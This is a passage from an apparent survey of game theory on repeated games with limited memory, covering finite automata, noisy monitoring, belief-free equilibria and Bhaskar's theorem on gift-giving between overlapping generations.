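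Bavly and Peretz found how much more memory is enough. Let k₁ and k₂ be the punishers' windows and k₃ the victim's, with k₁ ≤ k₂ ≤ k₃, and let |A| be the number of possible combinations of moves in a round. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their theorem implies:

> For every ε > 0 there is a k₀ such that, if all three windows are at least k₀, the victim's minmax payoff in the repeated game is at least its one-round minmax payoff minus 2√(ln|A| × k₂/k₃) minus ε.

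The proof treats shared memory as a limited supply. At any moment, the punishers can use at most k₂ rounds of history to coordinate. The victim can follow about k₃ rounds of play, so if k₃ is much larger than k₂, little coordination is available in each of those rounds.

The coin game has eight combinations of moves. Leaving ε aside, the formula guarantees the victim at least about −0.34 if the victim remembers 1,000 times as many rounds as the punishers, and at least about −0.28 if it remembers 10,000 times as many. If the victim remembers less than about 133 times as many, the formula doesn't help, because the victim can already secure −1/2 without it.

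For long windows, the results fit together as follows, with k as the window of both punishers and m as the victim's:

| Relative memory | Victim's minmax payoff in the coin game |
|---|---|
| k is exponentially larger than m | −1, because the punishers can predict the victim |
| k exceeds m by a large constant factor, but (log k)/m → 0 | −1/2 |
| k and m are similar | between −1/2 and −1/4 |
| k/m → 0, but (log m)/k → 0 | −1/4, as with unlimited memory |
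| m is exponentially larger than k | 0, because the victim can predict the punishers |

If the punishers' windows differ in length, the condition k/m → 0 applies to the longer window and (log m)/k → 0 to the shorter. For finite automata, the bound depends on the ratio of the logarithms of their state counts, because the number of possible windows grows exponentially with window length.

A folk theorem still holds approximately in these games, but with the new minmax payoffs. A player with a longer memory is harder to punish, so others can force fewer bad outcomes on it by threatening punishment. But the same threats may also be needed to support outcomes that are good for the group.

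### Why players drop a punishment they never use

So far players have used as much memory as they are allowed. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, assumes instead that they pay a tiny fee for each state of their machine, whether or not they use it. Players care first about their average payoff per round and only use the number of states to break ties. Grim trigger then fails in four steps:

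1. Both players use a machine with one cooperating state and one punishing state. They cooperate in every round and get 3, so neither machine ever enters its punishing state.
2. Player 1 drops the punishing state. A machine that always cooperates still gets 3, and it has one state fewer.
3. Player 2 no longer faces a threat, so it switches to a machine that always defects and gets 4.
4. Player 1 now gets 0, so it starts to defect as well.

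Tit-for-tat fails for the same reason. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and human abilities that decay when nobody uses them regularly.

Players can preserve the threat of punishment by carrying it out once at the start. Suppose both players use win-stay, lose-shift but begin by defecting. They defect together in the first round and cooperate from then on, so each machine uses both of its states. A machine that always cooperates would never get the other player to cooperate, and one that always defects would average 2.5. So neither player can drop a state without lowering its payoff, and this is a Nash equilibrium in which both players average 3.

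However, each player would like to drop its punishing state after the first round. Rubinstein rules this out with a stronger requirement, semi-perfect equilibrium, under which no player wants to change its machine at any point during the agreed play. Each state must then stay useful, so players can punish only with states they also use in their normal cycle.

Taking turns meets this requirement. Suppose each machine has one state that cooperates for a single round and then switches to defecting, and another that defects until the other player cooperates. If the machines start in opposite states, the players take turns exploiting each other and each average a payoff of 2. If a player refuses to cooperate when its turn comes, the other keeps defecting until it does, and a player that never cooperates averages only 1. The defecting state is therefore used both to exploit the other player and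 to punish it.

Permanent cooperation doesn't meet the requirement, because it leaves no state for punishment. Adding regular rounds of mutual defection doesn't help either. The worst a machine can do to a defector is go to the start of the harshest run of mutual defection in the cycle. But the players go there anyway after the last cooperative round before that run, so a player who defects in that round gains 1 and loses nothing.

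Rubinstein also proves that, within the cycle, both players must change their moves at the same time. If player 1 kept the same move while player 2 changed moves, player 1 could use a single state for both rounds and leave it when player 2's move changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players must therefore switch either between mutual cooperation and mutual defection or between the two one-sided outcomes. With the payoffs used here, the only possible average payoffs are 1 for each player, or pairs that add up to 4 and give each player more than 1.

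Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, drop the requirement that players never want to change machines midway. In symmetric games with two actions per player, they find that equilibrium payoffs must lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table. Players can always attain those on the main diagonal, so mutual cooperation is possible again. But the folk theorem's example of (3.5, 1.5) is impossible, because it requires a mix of mutual cooperation and one-sided exploitation. The folk theorem allows a four-sided region of payoffs, which a slight preference for machines with fewer states reduces to two line segments.

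### Hiding which states are in use

Hernández and Solan (2018), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, argue that this result depends on two assumptions. Abreu and Rubinstein's players each choose a machine without randomizing, and they would accept a machine of any size for the smallest gain in payoff. Hernández and Solan let players choose machines at random and subtract c from a player's average payoff for each state in that player's machine. As c tends to 0, equilibria can approximate every feasible pair of payoffs above the pure-strategy minmax payoffs, and the total amount subtracted for the machines also tends to 0.

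The construction uses the same prisoner's dilemma as here. For a large number k, the players first defect together for k³ rounds. They then alternate between k rounds of mutual cooperation and k rounds of mutual defection, for a total of 2k² + k + 1 rounds. Finally, they repeat a short cycle that gives approximately the target payoffs. Almost any deviation sends the other player's machine back to its initial state, which begins another k³ rounds of defection. Because this punishment is also the first phase of the agreed play, the players can't save memory by leaving it out.

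The middle phase exists to provide states that the machines can reuse in the final cycle. This saves states, but a reused state must accept both of the opponent's possible moves, since one belongs to the middle phase and the other to the final cycle. An opponent who knew which states were reused could deviate there without punishment. Each player therefore chooses the reused states at random. An opponent would need a much larger machine to find them, and the extra states would cost more than the opponent could gain by deviating.

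Abreu and Rubinstein worried that randomising is itself complex. Hernández and Solan reply that the person choosing the machine may be more sophisticated than the machine. They compare the players to employers who train salespeople and buyers. A salesperson follows fixed instructions but meets buyers from many firms, whose different training looks random from outside.

For k = 100, each machine in this construction has just over a million states, and the final cycle has nine rounds. To keep the total cost below 0.1 a round, each state must cost less than a ten-millionth. The players also begin with a million rounds of mutual defection, which they accept because they care only about the long-run average, but which players who discount the future to any noticeable degree would reject. The equilibrium also fails Rubinstein's stronger requirement, since players would want to drop the punishing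 states after the first phase. The proof covers only two players, because it is unclear how one machine could use separate punishments for several opponents during agreed play.

The results also depend on what counts as a cost, and Rubinstein calls the number of states a naive measure. *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs* reports simulations in which a population of machines evolved to cooperate in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation broke down when the simulations penalized larger machines, but not when they penalized frequent switching between states.

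### Machines that cannot count to the last round

A cost on memory can destroy cooperation in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, but a fixed limit on memory can create it when the number of rounds is finite and known. The usual argument for always defecting works backward from the last round, but a player with little memory may be unable to tell when that round has come.

Suppose the game has 100 rounds and the other player uses grim trigger. The only profitable deviation is to defect only in round 100. Defecting one round earlier would gain 1 and then lose 2. While the other player keeps cooperating, a machine receives the same input in every round, so it can count rounds only by entering a new state each time. If it returns to an earlier state, it repeats what it did before and never reaches the planned defection. It therefore needs 100 states to defect only in the last round.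 If both players have between 2 and 99 states, grim trigger is a Nash equilibrium in which they cooperate in all 100 rounds.

Limiting one player's memory can be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose player 1 has at most 98 states and player 2 can count to 100. Player 2 cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last, but if player 1 defects first, player 2 defects from then on. Player 1 would gain by defecting in round 99, but its machine cannot count that far, and defecting earlier gains it nothing. Player 1 therefore sticks to grim trigger and averages 2.97 per round, while player 2 averages 3.01.

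Neyman had proved a much stronger result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). For any positive integer k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both players' machines have between T^(1/k) and Tᵏ states, some mixed-strategy equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within 1/k of the cooperative payoff. For k = 10, each player averages at least 2.9.

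The upper limit of Tᵏ states is far more than a machine needs to count to T, so the simple argument no longer works. The agreed play must use up the machines' states in another way. Each player can do this by opening with long random sequences of moves to which the other must respond correctly. A machine that can respond to all of them has too few states left to count the remaining rounds.

*Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to other two-player games and requires only one of the two machines to be smaller than exponential in the number of rounds. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) shows that, under bounds on complexity, cooperation is also possible in almost all rounds when one player is a finite automaton and the other is a perceptron, a simple form of neural network.

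If both machines are large enough, on the order of an exponential in T, the equilibria are the same as without any limit, and the players defect in every round. Neyman presents limited complexity as a way to reconcile theory with experiments in which people cooperate despite a known last round. This explanation is more plausible for long games than for short ones, since people can easily count a small number of rounds.

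## Mistakes and noisy observation

In most of the equilibria described so far, the threat of punishment is enough, so players never have to carry it out. But when players see each other's moves only through noisy signals, bad signals appear even if everyone cooperates. If players dismissed every bad signal as chance, anyone could defect without being punished. So they have to punish from time to time, even though they know that in equilibrium nobody has defected.

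### What false alarms cost

Take again the rule of defecting if any of the last k rounds had exactly one defector, but suppose the players hear a public alarm instead of seeing each other's moves. The alarm always sounds after a one-sided defection, and it sounds falsely in 5% of other rounds, whether both players cooperated or both defected. The players now defect if the alarm sounded in any of the last k rounds. As is usual in this literature, a player learns nothing more from its own payoff, so the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 are averages.

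The rule deters defection if

2(0.95δ + (0.95δ)² + ... + (0.95δ)ᵏ) ≥ 1.

This is the earlier condition with 0.95δ in place of δ. A defection deprives the defector of a round of cooperation only if no false alarm would have prevented cooperation in that round anyway, and the probability of this is multiplied by 0.95 with each round. In the long run, the players cooperate whenever the last k rounds had no false alarms, which happens with probability 0.95ᵏ.

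| Window | Lowest δ that deters | Share of rounds with cooperation | Average payoff in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.526 | 95% | 2.90 |
| 2 rounds | 0.385 | 90% | 2.81 |
| 3 rounds | 0.361 | 86% | 2.71 |
| 10 rounds | 0.351 | 60% | 2.20 |
| Unlimited | 0.351 | 0% | 1.00 |

A longer memory window lowers players' payoffs only when there is noise, because each extra round of memory increases the loss from every false alarm. Players therefore do best with the shortest window that deters defection. Players with δ = 0.4 should remember two rounds, and players with δ above 0.526 should remember one. If players never forget, the first false alarm permanently ends cooperation.

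A window can also be too short to deter defection, however patient the agents are. Suppose the alarm sounds after only half of all one-sided defections. Defecting then raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to 50%. One round of punishment lowers the defector's payoff by 2, so the expected loss is at most 0.45 × 2 = 0.9, which is less than the gain of 1 from defecting. Two rounds of punishment are enough if δ is at least about 0.68.

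Patience can't eliminate the loss from false alarms either. In the original example, where the alarm catches every one-sided defection, each alarm must reduce a player's payoff by at least 1/0.95, or about 1.05, to deter defection. Since 5% of cooperative rounds bring a false alarm, players who always act alike can average at most about 2.947. Very patient players could reach this average with a one-round window by using a public coin toss to excuse nearly half of the alarms.

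### When no finite memory is long enough

In *Finite Memory and Imperfect Monitoring*, Cole and Kocherlakota (2001) study how much players lose in such games if they remember only the last K public signals. They consider symmetric equilibria, in which both players choose the same action after every history. For some parameters, a large enough finite K supports the same payoffs as unlimited memory, but for others, not all of those payoffs can be approached even as K grows. Mailath and Olszewski describe the set of payoffs under finite memory as degenerate in the latter cases.

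Such a collapse can occur in our running example of the prisoner's dilemma if we replace the alarm with a signal of joint success. Suppose two partners see only whether their project went well. The chance of a good result is 95% if both cooperate, 55% if one does and 10% if neither does.

Suppose two histories differ only in the oldest result the players still remember. The players forget that result after this round, so it can't affect anything later. Let Δ be the value of a player's future after a good result today minus its value after a bad one, both discounted to today. Δ is therefore the same after both histories.

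- For both to cooperate, neither may gain by defecting alone. That would gain 1 and lower the chance of a good result by 40 percentage points, so 0.40Δ must be at least 1, and Δ at least 2.5.
- For both to defect, neither may gain by cooperating alone. That would cost 1 and raise the chance of a good result by 45 points, so 0.45Δ can be at most 1, and Δ at most about 2.22.

No value of Δ satisfies both conditions, so the players can't cooperate after one history and defect after the other. Randomising doesn't help, because for each Δ there is only one probability of cooperating that both players would be willing to use. The oldest result therefore has no influence, and a strategy with memory K uses only K − 1 results. The same argument then removes the next oldest result, and so on until none are left. Players whose actions don't depend on any past result have no reason to cooperate, so both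 defect in every round.

This comparison doesn't depend on the discount factor δ, so more patience doesn't help. A longer window doesn't help either, because every finite window has an oldest result. With unlimited memory, the partners can cooperate until the first bad result and then defect forever. This deters defection when δ is at least about 0.57, and at δ = 0.9 it gives each partner a discounted average payoff of about 2.38.

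Let p, q and r be the chances of a good result when two, one or no players cooperate. The collapse occurs when q − r is larger than p − q, so that one player's cooperation matters more when the other defects. If q is 0.30 instead of 0.55, a window of one round is enough, provided δ lies between about 0.47 and 0.8. The players cooperate after a good result and defect after a bad one. Above 0.8, a player prefers to cooperate alone during the punishment in the hope of ending it early. The alarm rule doesn't have this problem, because cooperating alone during a punishment always sets off the alarm again.

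The collapse also happens only if players ignore their own past moves. If each partner remembers its own last move as well as the last result, it can defect because it defected in the previous round. Permanent punishment is then a Nash equilibrium with a one-round memory window, much as grim trigger was when players saw each other's moves.

*A Minority Game with Bounded Recall*, by Renault, Scarsini and Tomala, studies a game in which three players each choose one of two rooms. A player alone in a room gets 1 and everyone else gets 0, and the players are told only which room was more crowded. When strategies depend only on these announcements, the equilibrium payoffs approach those under unlimited memory as players remember more rounds. When strategies also depend on players' own past moves, a memory of three rounds can support an equilibrium payoff that is impossible with unlimited memory,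 but only if a player who deviates also has a short memory.

### When each player has its own signal

So far, both players have seen the same signal, so they always agree on whether to punish. Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, study what happens when each player has a private copy of the signal and the copies occasionally differ. In this setting, forgetting is an advantage. Their main positive result says roughly the following:

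In a game with public signals where any signal can follow any combination of actions, players' behaviour in a strict equilibrium may depend only on the last L signals. The strategies in such an equilibrium still form a Nash equilibrium if each player instead sees a private signal that is close enough to a copy of the public one.

Suppose the players' copies of the signal differ in one round out of a thousand. A player who remembers two rounds is then about 99.8% sure that the other's window matches its own. In a strict equilibrium each player would lose by changing its action, so a small doubt isn't enough to make it change. Any disagreement also disappears when the signal that caused it leaves the window. With a longer window, the copies must match more often, because there are more rounds in which they can differ.

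Under grim trigger, a single disagreement can last forever. Mailath and Morris illustrate this with the running prisoner's dilemma, with 1 subtracted from every payoff. Suppose the chances of a good result are again 95%, 55% and 10%, and player 1 privately sees a bad result in the first round. Player 1 starts to defect, since player 2 has almost certainly seen the same result and will defect too. But then player 1 sees one good result after another. A good result has a 55% chance if player 2 is still cooperating and only a 10% chance if player 2 is defecting, so each one multiplies the odds that player 2 missed the bad result by 5.5.

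If these odds start at 1 to 999, they are close to even after four good results. At δ = 0.9, player 1 prefers to resume cooperating once it thinks there is about a 20% chance that player 2 is still cooperating. So it won't carry out the permanent punishment, and grim trigger is no longer an equilibrium. This can happen however closely the copies match, although with a closer match it takes a longer run of good results to change player 1's mind.

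If q is smaller than r, the problem doesn't arise in this simple form. Good results during the punishment are then evidence that both players are defecting, which supports player 1's decision. But Mailath and Morris show that more detailed private signals can bring the problem back. If player 1 can distinguish two kinds of good result, one kind may still be evidence that player 2 is cooperating, and a long run of it has the same effect.

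They prove more generally that if a strict equilibrium uses finitely many states and lets early signals influence behaviour indefinitely, it breaks down in every nearby game with rich enough private signals. Phelan and Skrzypacz (2015), in *Recall and private monitoring*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the signals are nearly public. They consider finite automata that can move from any combination of states to any other in some fixed number of rounds. Even with a correlating device, such strategies can be strict equilibria only if a player whose automaton has D states uses nothing older than its last D − 1 observations. A two-state automaton must therefore react only to the last round. This result doesn't cover grim trigger, which never leaves its punishing state.

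Unlimited memory therefore offers less of an advantage in the partnership example than it first seemed. If one player's effort matters more when the other is shirking, and p is larger than q, then q must also be larger than r. Grim trigger fails with slightly private signals exactly when q is larger than r. In these games, symmetric strategies with a finite window of public signals support no cooperation, and grim trigger, the simplest strategy with unlimited memory, supports it only if the players see exactly the same results.

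In 2002 Mailath and Morris also announced a folk theorem for signals that are both almost perfect and almost public, using strategies that they mistakenly believed had bounded recall. In 2006 they acknowledged the error and pointed to Mailath and Larry Samuelson's proof of a weaker result. Mailath and Olszewski, who call the original proof "fundamentally flawed", later proved such a theorem with their calendar and votes. The error doesn't affect the result on strict equilibria with bounded recall.

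### Making the other player indifferent

These results require private signals that nearly always agree. If players make independent errors, even starting a punishment becomes hard to justify. Suppose both players are supposed to cooperate in the first round, and player 1 thinks it sees player 2 defect. In equilibrium player 2 has cooperated, so player 1 must have misread the move. Player 2 has probably seen no defection and will go on cooperating, so player 1 prefers not to punish. But if player 1 never punishes, player 2 can defect without risk.

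*The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (2021) describes the standard answer as letting players randomise between cooperating and defecting, so that a bad signal might reflect a real defection. Belief-free equilibria go further by having each player randomise so that the other is indifferent between its actions, whatever it believes about what its opponent has seen. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki published such a construction for the prisoner's dilemma in 2002.

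In the running game, one round of memory is enough. Suppose each player misreads the other's move in 5% of rounds, independently of the other's errors. Each cooperates with probability a after seeing cooperation and with a lower probability b after seeing defection. Cooperating costs a player 1 today, whatever the other does. It also raises the chance that the other sees cooperation from 5% to 95%, so the other becomes more likely to cooperate in the next round by 0.9(a − b). The other's cooperation is worth 3. There is no further effect, because after the next round the other reacts to a newer move. The player is therefore indifferent if

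3δ × 0.9(a − b) = 1.

At δ = 0.9, a − b must be about 0.41. The players do best with a = 1, which makes b about 0.59, so they always cooperate after apparent cooperation and forgive about 59% of apparent defections. Neither can gain by deviating from this rule after any history, and their average payoff is about 2.94.

Tit-for-tat does much worse with the same errors. A misreading starts a cycle of retaliation that only another misreading can end. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players cooperate in half of all rounds and average a payoff of 2, however rare their errors are.

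The indifference condition also explains why tit-for-tat was subgame perfect only at δ = 1/3. Without errors, the condition is 3δ(a − b) = 1, and tit-for-tat has a = 1 and b = 0. More patient players care more about retaliation, so retaliation must be less certain to keep them indifferent. With 5% errors, the construction works if δ is at least about 0.37.

In prisoner's dilemmas where the gain from defecting depends on the other player's move, the players must satisfy two equations rather than one, the first for when the other player cooperates and the second for when it defects. Each player generally also has to take its own last move into account.

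Belief-free equilibria have a weakness: players have no positive reason to follow them. A player who has just seen a defection gains nothing by forgiving it with probability 0.59 instead of always or never. But if it forgave more often, the other player would prefer to defect in every round. *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* objects that these equilibria lose the intuitive link between current and future behaviour that makes repeated games interesting. Mailath and Morris note that belief-free equilibria also can't support a folk theorem for every payoff table, although variations on them can.

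Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski used indifference to prove a folk theorem for bounded recall with noisy public signals. In a 2006 version, summarised by Mailath and Olszewski, the players divide the game into blocks of rounds. After each block, they use their actions to encode the payoffs they are to receive in the next one, so they can forget the block that has just ended. The players report honestly only if they are indifferent between several messages, so the strategies depend on the exact signal probabilities. The memory window also has to grow as the players become more patient, unlike in Barlo and colleagues' construction for players who see every move.

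This is consistent with the collapse in the partnership game. Hörner and Olszewski build on an older folk theorem that requires public signals to help distinguish one player's deviation from another's. The partnership game doesn't meet this requirement, because a bad result is equally likely whichever partner shirks. The players must also act alike after every history.

### Testing for defection

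Players can also reduce false punishments by collecting more evidence before they act. Capitaine and colleagues offer two designs for a test of whether players are following an agreed lottery. They compare the test to anti-doping checks, in which authorities look for suspicious patterns in an athlete's blood values over time because no single sample is conclusive.

The first design is to test continuously, for example by keeping a running score for each player. Suppose the players have agreed to cooperate with probability 0.9 and want to catch anyone who defects half the time. Each player's score starts at 1. Each defection multiplies it by 5, because a player who defects half the time is five times as likely to defect as an honest player, and each cooperation multiplies it by 5/9. For an honest player, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and a standard inequality then implies that the score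 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If the others start to punish at 100, an honest player therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being punished, even in an infinitely long game. They catch someone who defects half the time after about ten rounds on average.

However, a player can build up credit with such a score. After cooperating ten times in a row, it could defect six times in a row and keep its score below 100. Capitaine and colleagues' continuous test yields a Nash equilibrium only against players that deviate in the same way in every round, and the equilibrium isn't subgame perfect.

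The second design divides the game into batches of a fixed length and tests each batch separately, so good behaviour in one batch can't offset deviations in the next. This handles every kind of deviation and yields a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in a slightly relaxed sense that lets players disregard very unlikely histories. It also needs less memory, because players can discard each batch after testing it and remember only whether punishment has begun.

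The drawback is that the risk of a false punishment accumulates with each batch. If honest players have a 1% chance of failing each batch, they have a 63% chance of starting to punish each other permanently by the end of the hundredth.

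## Why gifts between generations collapse when history is finite

Players who meet repeatedly can punish a defection themselves. In a line of generations, each agent acts only once, so a victim has to rely on someone else to punish the defector. This makes cooperation far more sensitive to lost history. Even agents who see recent acts perfectly and never make mistakes may have no credible way to punish.

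### The gift game

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the standard model of this situation in 1958. In it, people live for two periods. The young have food, the old have none, and food doesn't keep, so nobody can save for old age. The young can't lend to the old, because the old will be dead before repayment is due. But the young can feed the old and hope that the next generation will feed them.

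In the simplest version, each agent chooses once, when young, whether to give its predecessor a gift. The gift costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the receiver. When the agent is old, its own successor makes the same choice:

| Own choice | The successor gives | The successor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Give | 2 | −1 |
| Refuse | 3 | 0 |

These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma with 1 subtracted from each, but here each agent gives to one agent and receives from another. An agent that gets no gift can't retaliate, because it has already made its only move. The refuser's successor must punish the refuser, even though the refusal didn't harm the successor.

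If everyone gives, each agent gets 2 instead of 0, and the first old person, who never gave, gets 3. This works only because the generations never end. A last agent would refuse to give, so the agent before would refuse too, and so on back to the first. Karl Shell similarly writes in *Overlapping Generations* that the market outcome in the overlapping-generations model can be inefficient solely because the horizon is unbounded.

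The same game can arise inside an organisation. Suppose two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma in every period. Each serves for two periods, and at the end of each period the senior one leaves and a newcomer arrives. The senior colleague always defects because they have no future there. A junior who cooperates gets 0 instead of 1 and raises the senior's payoff from 1 to 4. The junior is in effect giving up 1 to give the senior 3, and can hope to receive the same gift from the next newcomer.

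### What a complete history makes possible

If every agent can see all earlier acts, grim trigger sustains giving. Each agent gives if everyone before it gave, and refuses otherwise. If no one has refused, an agent gets 2 by giving and 0 by refusing, since its successor would then refuse too. After any refusal, an agent expects nothing from its successor, so it would lose 1 by giving. Agents are therefore willing to give and to punish whenever the strategy requires it, which makes the strategy subgame perfect.

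However, one selfish agent then deprives all later generations of gifts. Under a milder rule, each agent gives unless its predecessor refused someone who deserved a gift, so only the culprit is punished. An agent who refuses a culprit still deserves a gift and gets one from its own successor, so it earns 3 by punishing, compared with 2 by forgiving.

To apply this rule, an agent whose predecessor refused must count the refusals since the last gift. If there was one, it was selfish. If there were two, the second was a justified punishment of the first. If there were three, the third was selfish, because its victim had been right to refuse. In general, an odd number means the predecessor was selfish. An agent with the full history can always count the refusals.

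Bhaskar and colleagues credit Kandori (1992) and Smith (1992) with folk theorems for games of this kind, assuming that short-lived players know everything that happened before them. They include Cremer's 1986 model of organisations whose managers serve for a limited time among such games. *Overlapping Generation Games with Mixed Strategies* proves a folk theorem for games where players see each other's actions but not the probabilities with which they were chosen. Never giving is also an equilibrium, however much agents know.

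### A rule with one flaw

Suppose that each agent sees only the last two acts. It can still apply the milder rule in most cases. If its predecessor gave, it gives. If its predecessor refused and the agent before that gave, the refusal was selfish, so the current agent refuses. But if both refused, it can't tell whether its predecessor was selfish or was punishing someone. Suppose that in this case it assumes the refusal was a punishment, and gives.

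The table shows what an agent gets by giving and by refusing if all later agents follow the rule:

| Last two acts, older first | The rule | Payoff from giving | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift, gift | Give | 2 | 0 |
| Refusal, gift | Give | 2 | 0 |
| Gift, refusal | Refuse | 2 | 3 |
| Refusal, refusal | Give | 2 | 3 |

The agent prefers to follow the rule in every case except the last, which is after two refusals. There, its successor will see only the more recent refusal and the agent's own act, and under the rule the successor will give whether the agent gives or refuses. The agent therefore gains 1 by refusing.

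This flaw can't be repaired, though it looks small because two refusals in a row never happen if everyone follows the rule. The last two rows have the same payoffs because they differ only in an act that the successor can't see, so an agent must behave the same way in both cases.

If an agent refuses whenever its predecessor refused, whether that refusal was selfish or a punishment, then an agent whose predecessor refused gets 2 by giving and 0 by refusing. It no longer wants to punish, because its successor would mistake the punishment for selfishness and refuse in turn. If agents instead give in both cases, everybody always gives. Refusing then has no consequences, so each agent prefers to refuse.

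### Bhaskar's theorem

No cleverer rule would succeed. Bhaskar (1994), in *Sustaining Inter-Generational Altruism When Social Memory Is Bounded*, showed that agents can't support gifts with pure strategies if each sees only what a finite number of its predecessors gave. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, found that even mild limits on information have this effect. In lecture notes on limited memory, Pei (2023), in *Lecture 14*, sets out a version for agents who can give any whole number of units up to some maximum. In words:

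> Suppose that (1) later agents never know more about a past act than earlier agents did, (2) there are infinitely many agents whose acts eventually become invisible to everyone who comes later, and (3) an agent's payoff is different for every combination of what it gives and what it receives. Then no agent gives anything in any pure-strategy equilibrium.

"Equilibrium" here excludes empty threats, which could support gifts in a Nash equilibrium even if agents see only their predecessor's act.

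For the proof, suppose that agents 11, 12 and 13 can see whether agent 10 gave, but agent 14 and all later agents can't.

1. Agent 13 ignores what agent 10 did. Compare two histories that differ only in agent 10's act. Agent 14 can't tell them apart, so it reacts to a gift from agent 13 in the same way after both, and likewise to a refusal. Agent 13 therefore chooses between the same two payoffs each time. These payoffs are never equal, so it makes the same choice.
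2. Agent 12 ignores it too. Agent 13 knows what agent 10 did but doesn't react to it, so agent 12 also chooses between the same two payoffs after both histories. The same reasoning then applies to agent 11.
3. Agent 10 refuses. Agent 11 will do the same thing whether or not agent 10 gives, so a gift would cost agent 10 1 and bring it nothing.
4. Agent 9 refuses, because agent 10 will refuse whatever agent 9 does. This gives agent 8 the same reason to refuse, and so on back to the first agent.

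Since there are infinitely many agents like agent 10, every agent comes before one of them. So nobody gives.

A longer window makes the proof longer but doesn't change the result. If each agent sees the last 1,000 acts, agent 1,010 is the last who can see what agent 10 did. Agent 1,010 ignores that act because agent 1,011 can't see it. Agent 1,009 then ignores it too, and the argument continues back to agent 11, taking 1,000 steps instead of the single step needed when each agent sees only one act.

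Real agents may not reason this far. With a window of 1,000 acts, agents following the milder rule can tell selfish refusals from punishments whenever the window contains a gift. If they give their predecessor the benefit of the doubt when it contains none, they want to break the rule only after 1,000 refusals in a row. The theorem shows that this unlikely case is enough to make giving collapse among agents who reason perfectly and expect others to do so. The same kind of reasoning rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, but people often cooperate in that game anyway.

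### How little forgetting it takes

The theorem holds even if society remembers 99.9% of acts forever. Suppose a public register preserves every act permanently, except that it deletes every thousandth agent's act ten generations after it occurs. By the argument above, agent 1,000 never gives, so agent 999 has no reason to give either, and neither does anyone before it. The same applies to everyone before agent 2,000, agent 3,000 and so on, so nobody ever gives. If the register deleted only finitely many acts, giving could begin after the last agent whose act it deleted.

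Knowing the date doesn't help agents in the gift game either. Mailath and Olszewski's two players could use a calendar to hold announcement rounds, in which both had to cooperate to end a punishment. But in the gift game only one agent acts at a time, so a single agent can always change what its successor sees.

The assumption about payoffs matters more than it might seem. Let r(1) be what agent 14 gives if agent 13 gave, and r(0) what it gives if agent 13 refused. If agent 13 gives after one history and refuses after the other, neither choice can be worse than the alternative:

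3r(1) − 1 ≥ 3r(0) and 3r(0) ≥ 3r(1) − 1.

Both conditions hold only if r(1) − r(0) = 1/3. This is impossible when agents must give a whole gift or nothing, since r(1) and r(0) can then only be 0 or 1.

But agents who can give fractions of a gift can meet this condition. Suppose each agent gives 2/3 of a gift plus 1/3 of whatever its predecessor gave. An agent who gives x then receives 2/3 + x/3, which is worth 2 + x to it, so it ends up with 2 whatever it gives. It is therefore willing to follow the rule after any history. If the first agent makes a full gift, so does everyone else. After a refusal, the following agents give 2/3, 8/9, 26/27 and so on, approaching a full gift.

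Bhaskar and colleagues note that, with perfectly divisible gifts, pure strategies can support efficient transfers even when social memory is finite. However, these equilibria don't survive small private shocks to agents' payoffs. In the example, an agent has no positive reason to give the prescribed amount, so the slightest preference for another amount would change its choice. Agents who can only make whole gifts can create the same indifference by randomising, but those equilibria don't survive such shocks either.

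### When knowing less helps

If later agents can know something about the past that earlier ones don't, gifts may survive. Suppose each agent learns only how many of the last two agents gave, and gives only if both did. Imagine an agent who learns that exactly one of them gave. There are two possibilities:

- If its predecessor refused, a gift would be wasted. The successor would count one gift from the last two agents and refuse.
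- If its predecessor gave and the agent before that refused, a gift would pay off. The successor would count two gifts and give in return.

The agent does better to refuse if it thinks the chance that its predecessor refused is above 2/3. This belief is plausible because one departure from the rule is enough to explain the count if the predecessor refused, while two agents must have broken the rule if the predecessor gave after an earlier refusal. The threat is therefore credible, and giving stops for good after a single refusal.

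This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's first assumption fails here. The successor's reaction depends on whether the predecessor gave, which the agent in the middle doesn't know. If that agent could see the last two acts separately, it would know when a gift would restart the giving, and the threat would unravel as before. Bhaskar and colleagues use this example, with a gift worth 2 instead of 3, to show that agents can sometimes sustain cooperation because they have less information. Since each agent strictly prefers to follow the rule, this equilibrium also survives small payoff shocks.

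### Why players who move together escape

In the prisoner's dilemma, two long-lived players can punish a defection forever while remembering only one round. Bhaskar's argument doesn't apply to them because they act at the same time.

Suppose player 2 defected alone in the last round, and both players will have forgotten this by the next. Player 1 expects player 2 to remember the defection and defect again now. If player 1 cooperates, the round will be one-sided and the punishment will continue. Had both cooperated in the last round, player 2 would cooperate now, and player 1 could keep cooperation going by doing the same. Player 1's choice therefore has different consequences after the two histories, even though both are about to be forgotten. The same is true for player 2, so each player's response to the old defection gives the other a reason to respond. In the gift game, the last agent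 who can see an act lacks this reason, because nobody else is responding to the act at the same time.

Bhaskar and colleagues illustrate the difference with their chain store, which faces a series of competitors who each see only the previous period. Suppose first that the competitor decides whether to enter the market, and the store then decides whether to fight or give way. Competitors might follow the rule of entering only if the store gave way in the previous period. A patient store would then fight every entrant to keep the next one out. But a competitor who expects a fight should stay out even if the store has just given way. Giving way therefore does not attract the next competitor, so the store has no reason to fight.

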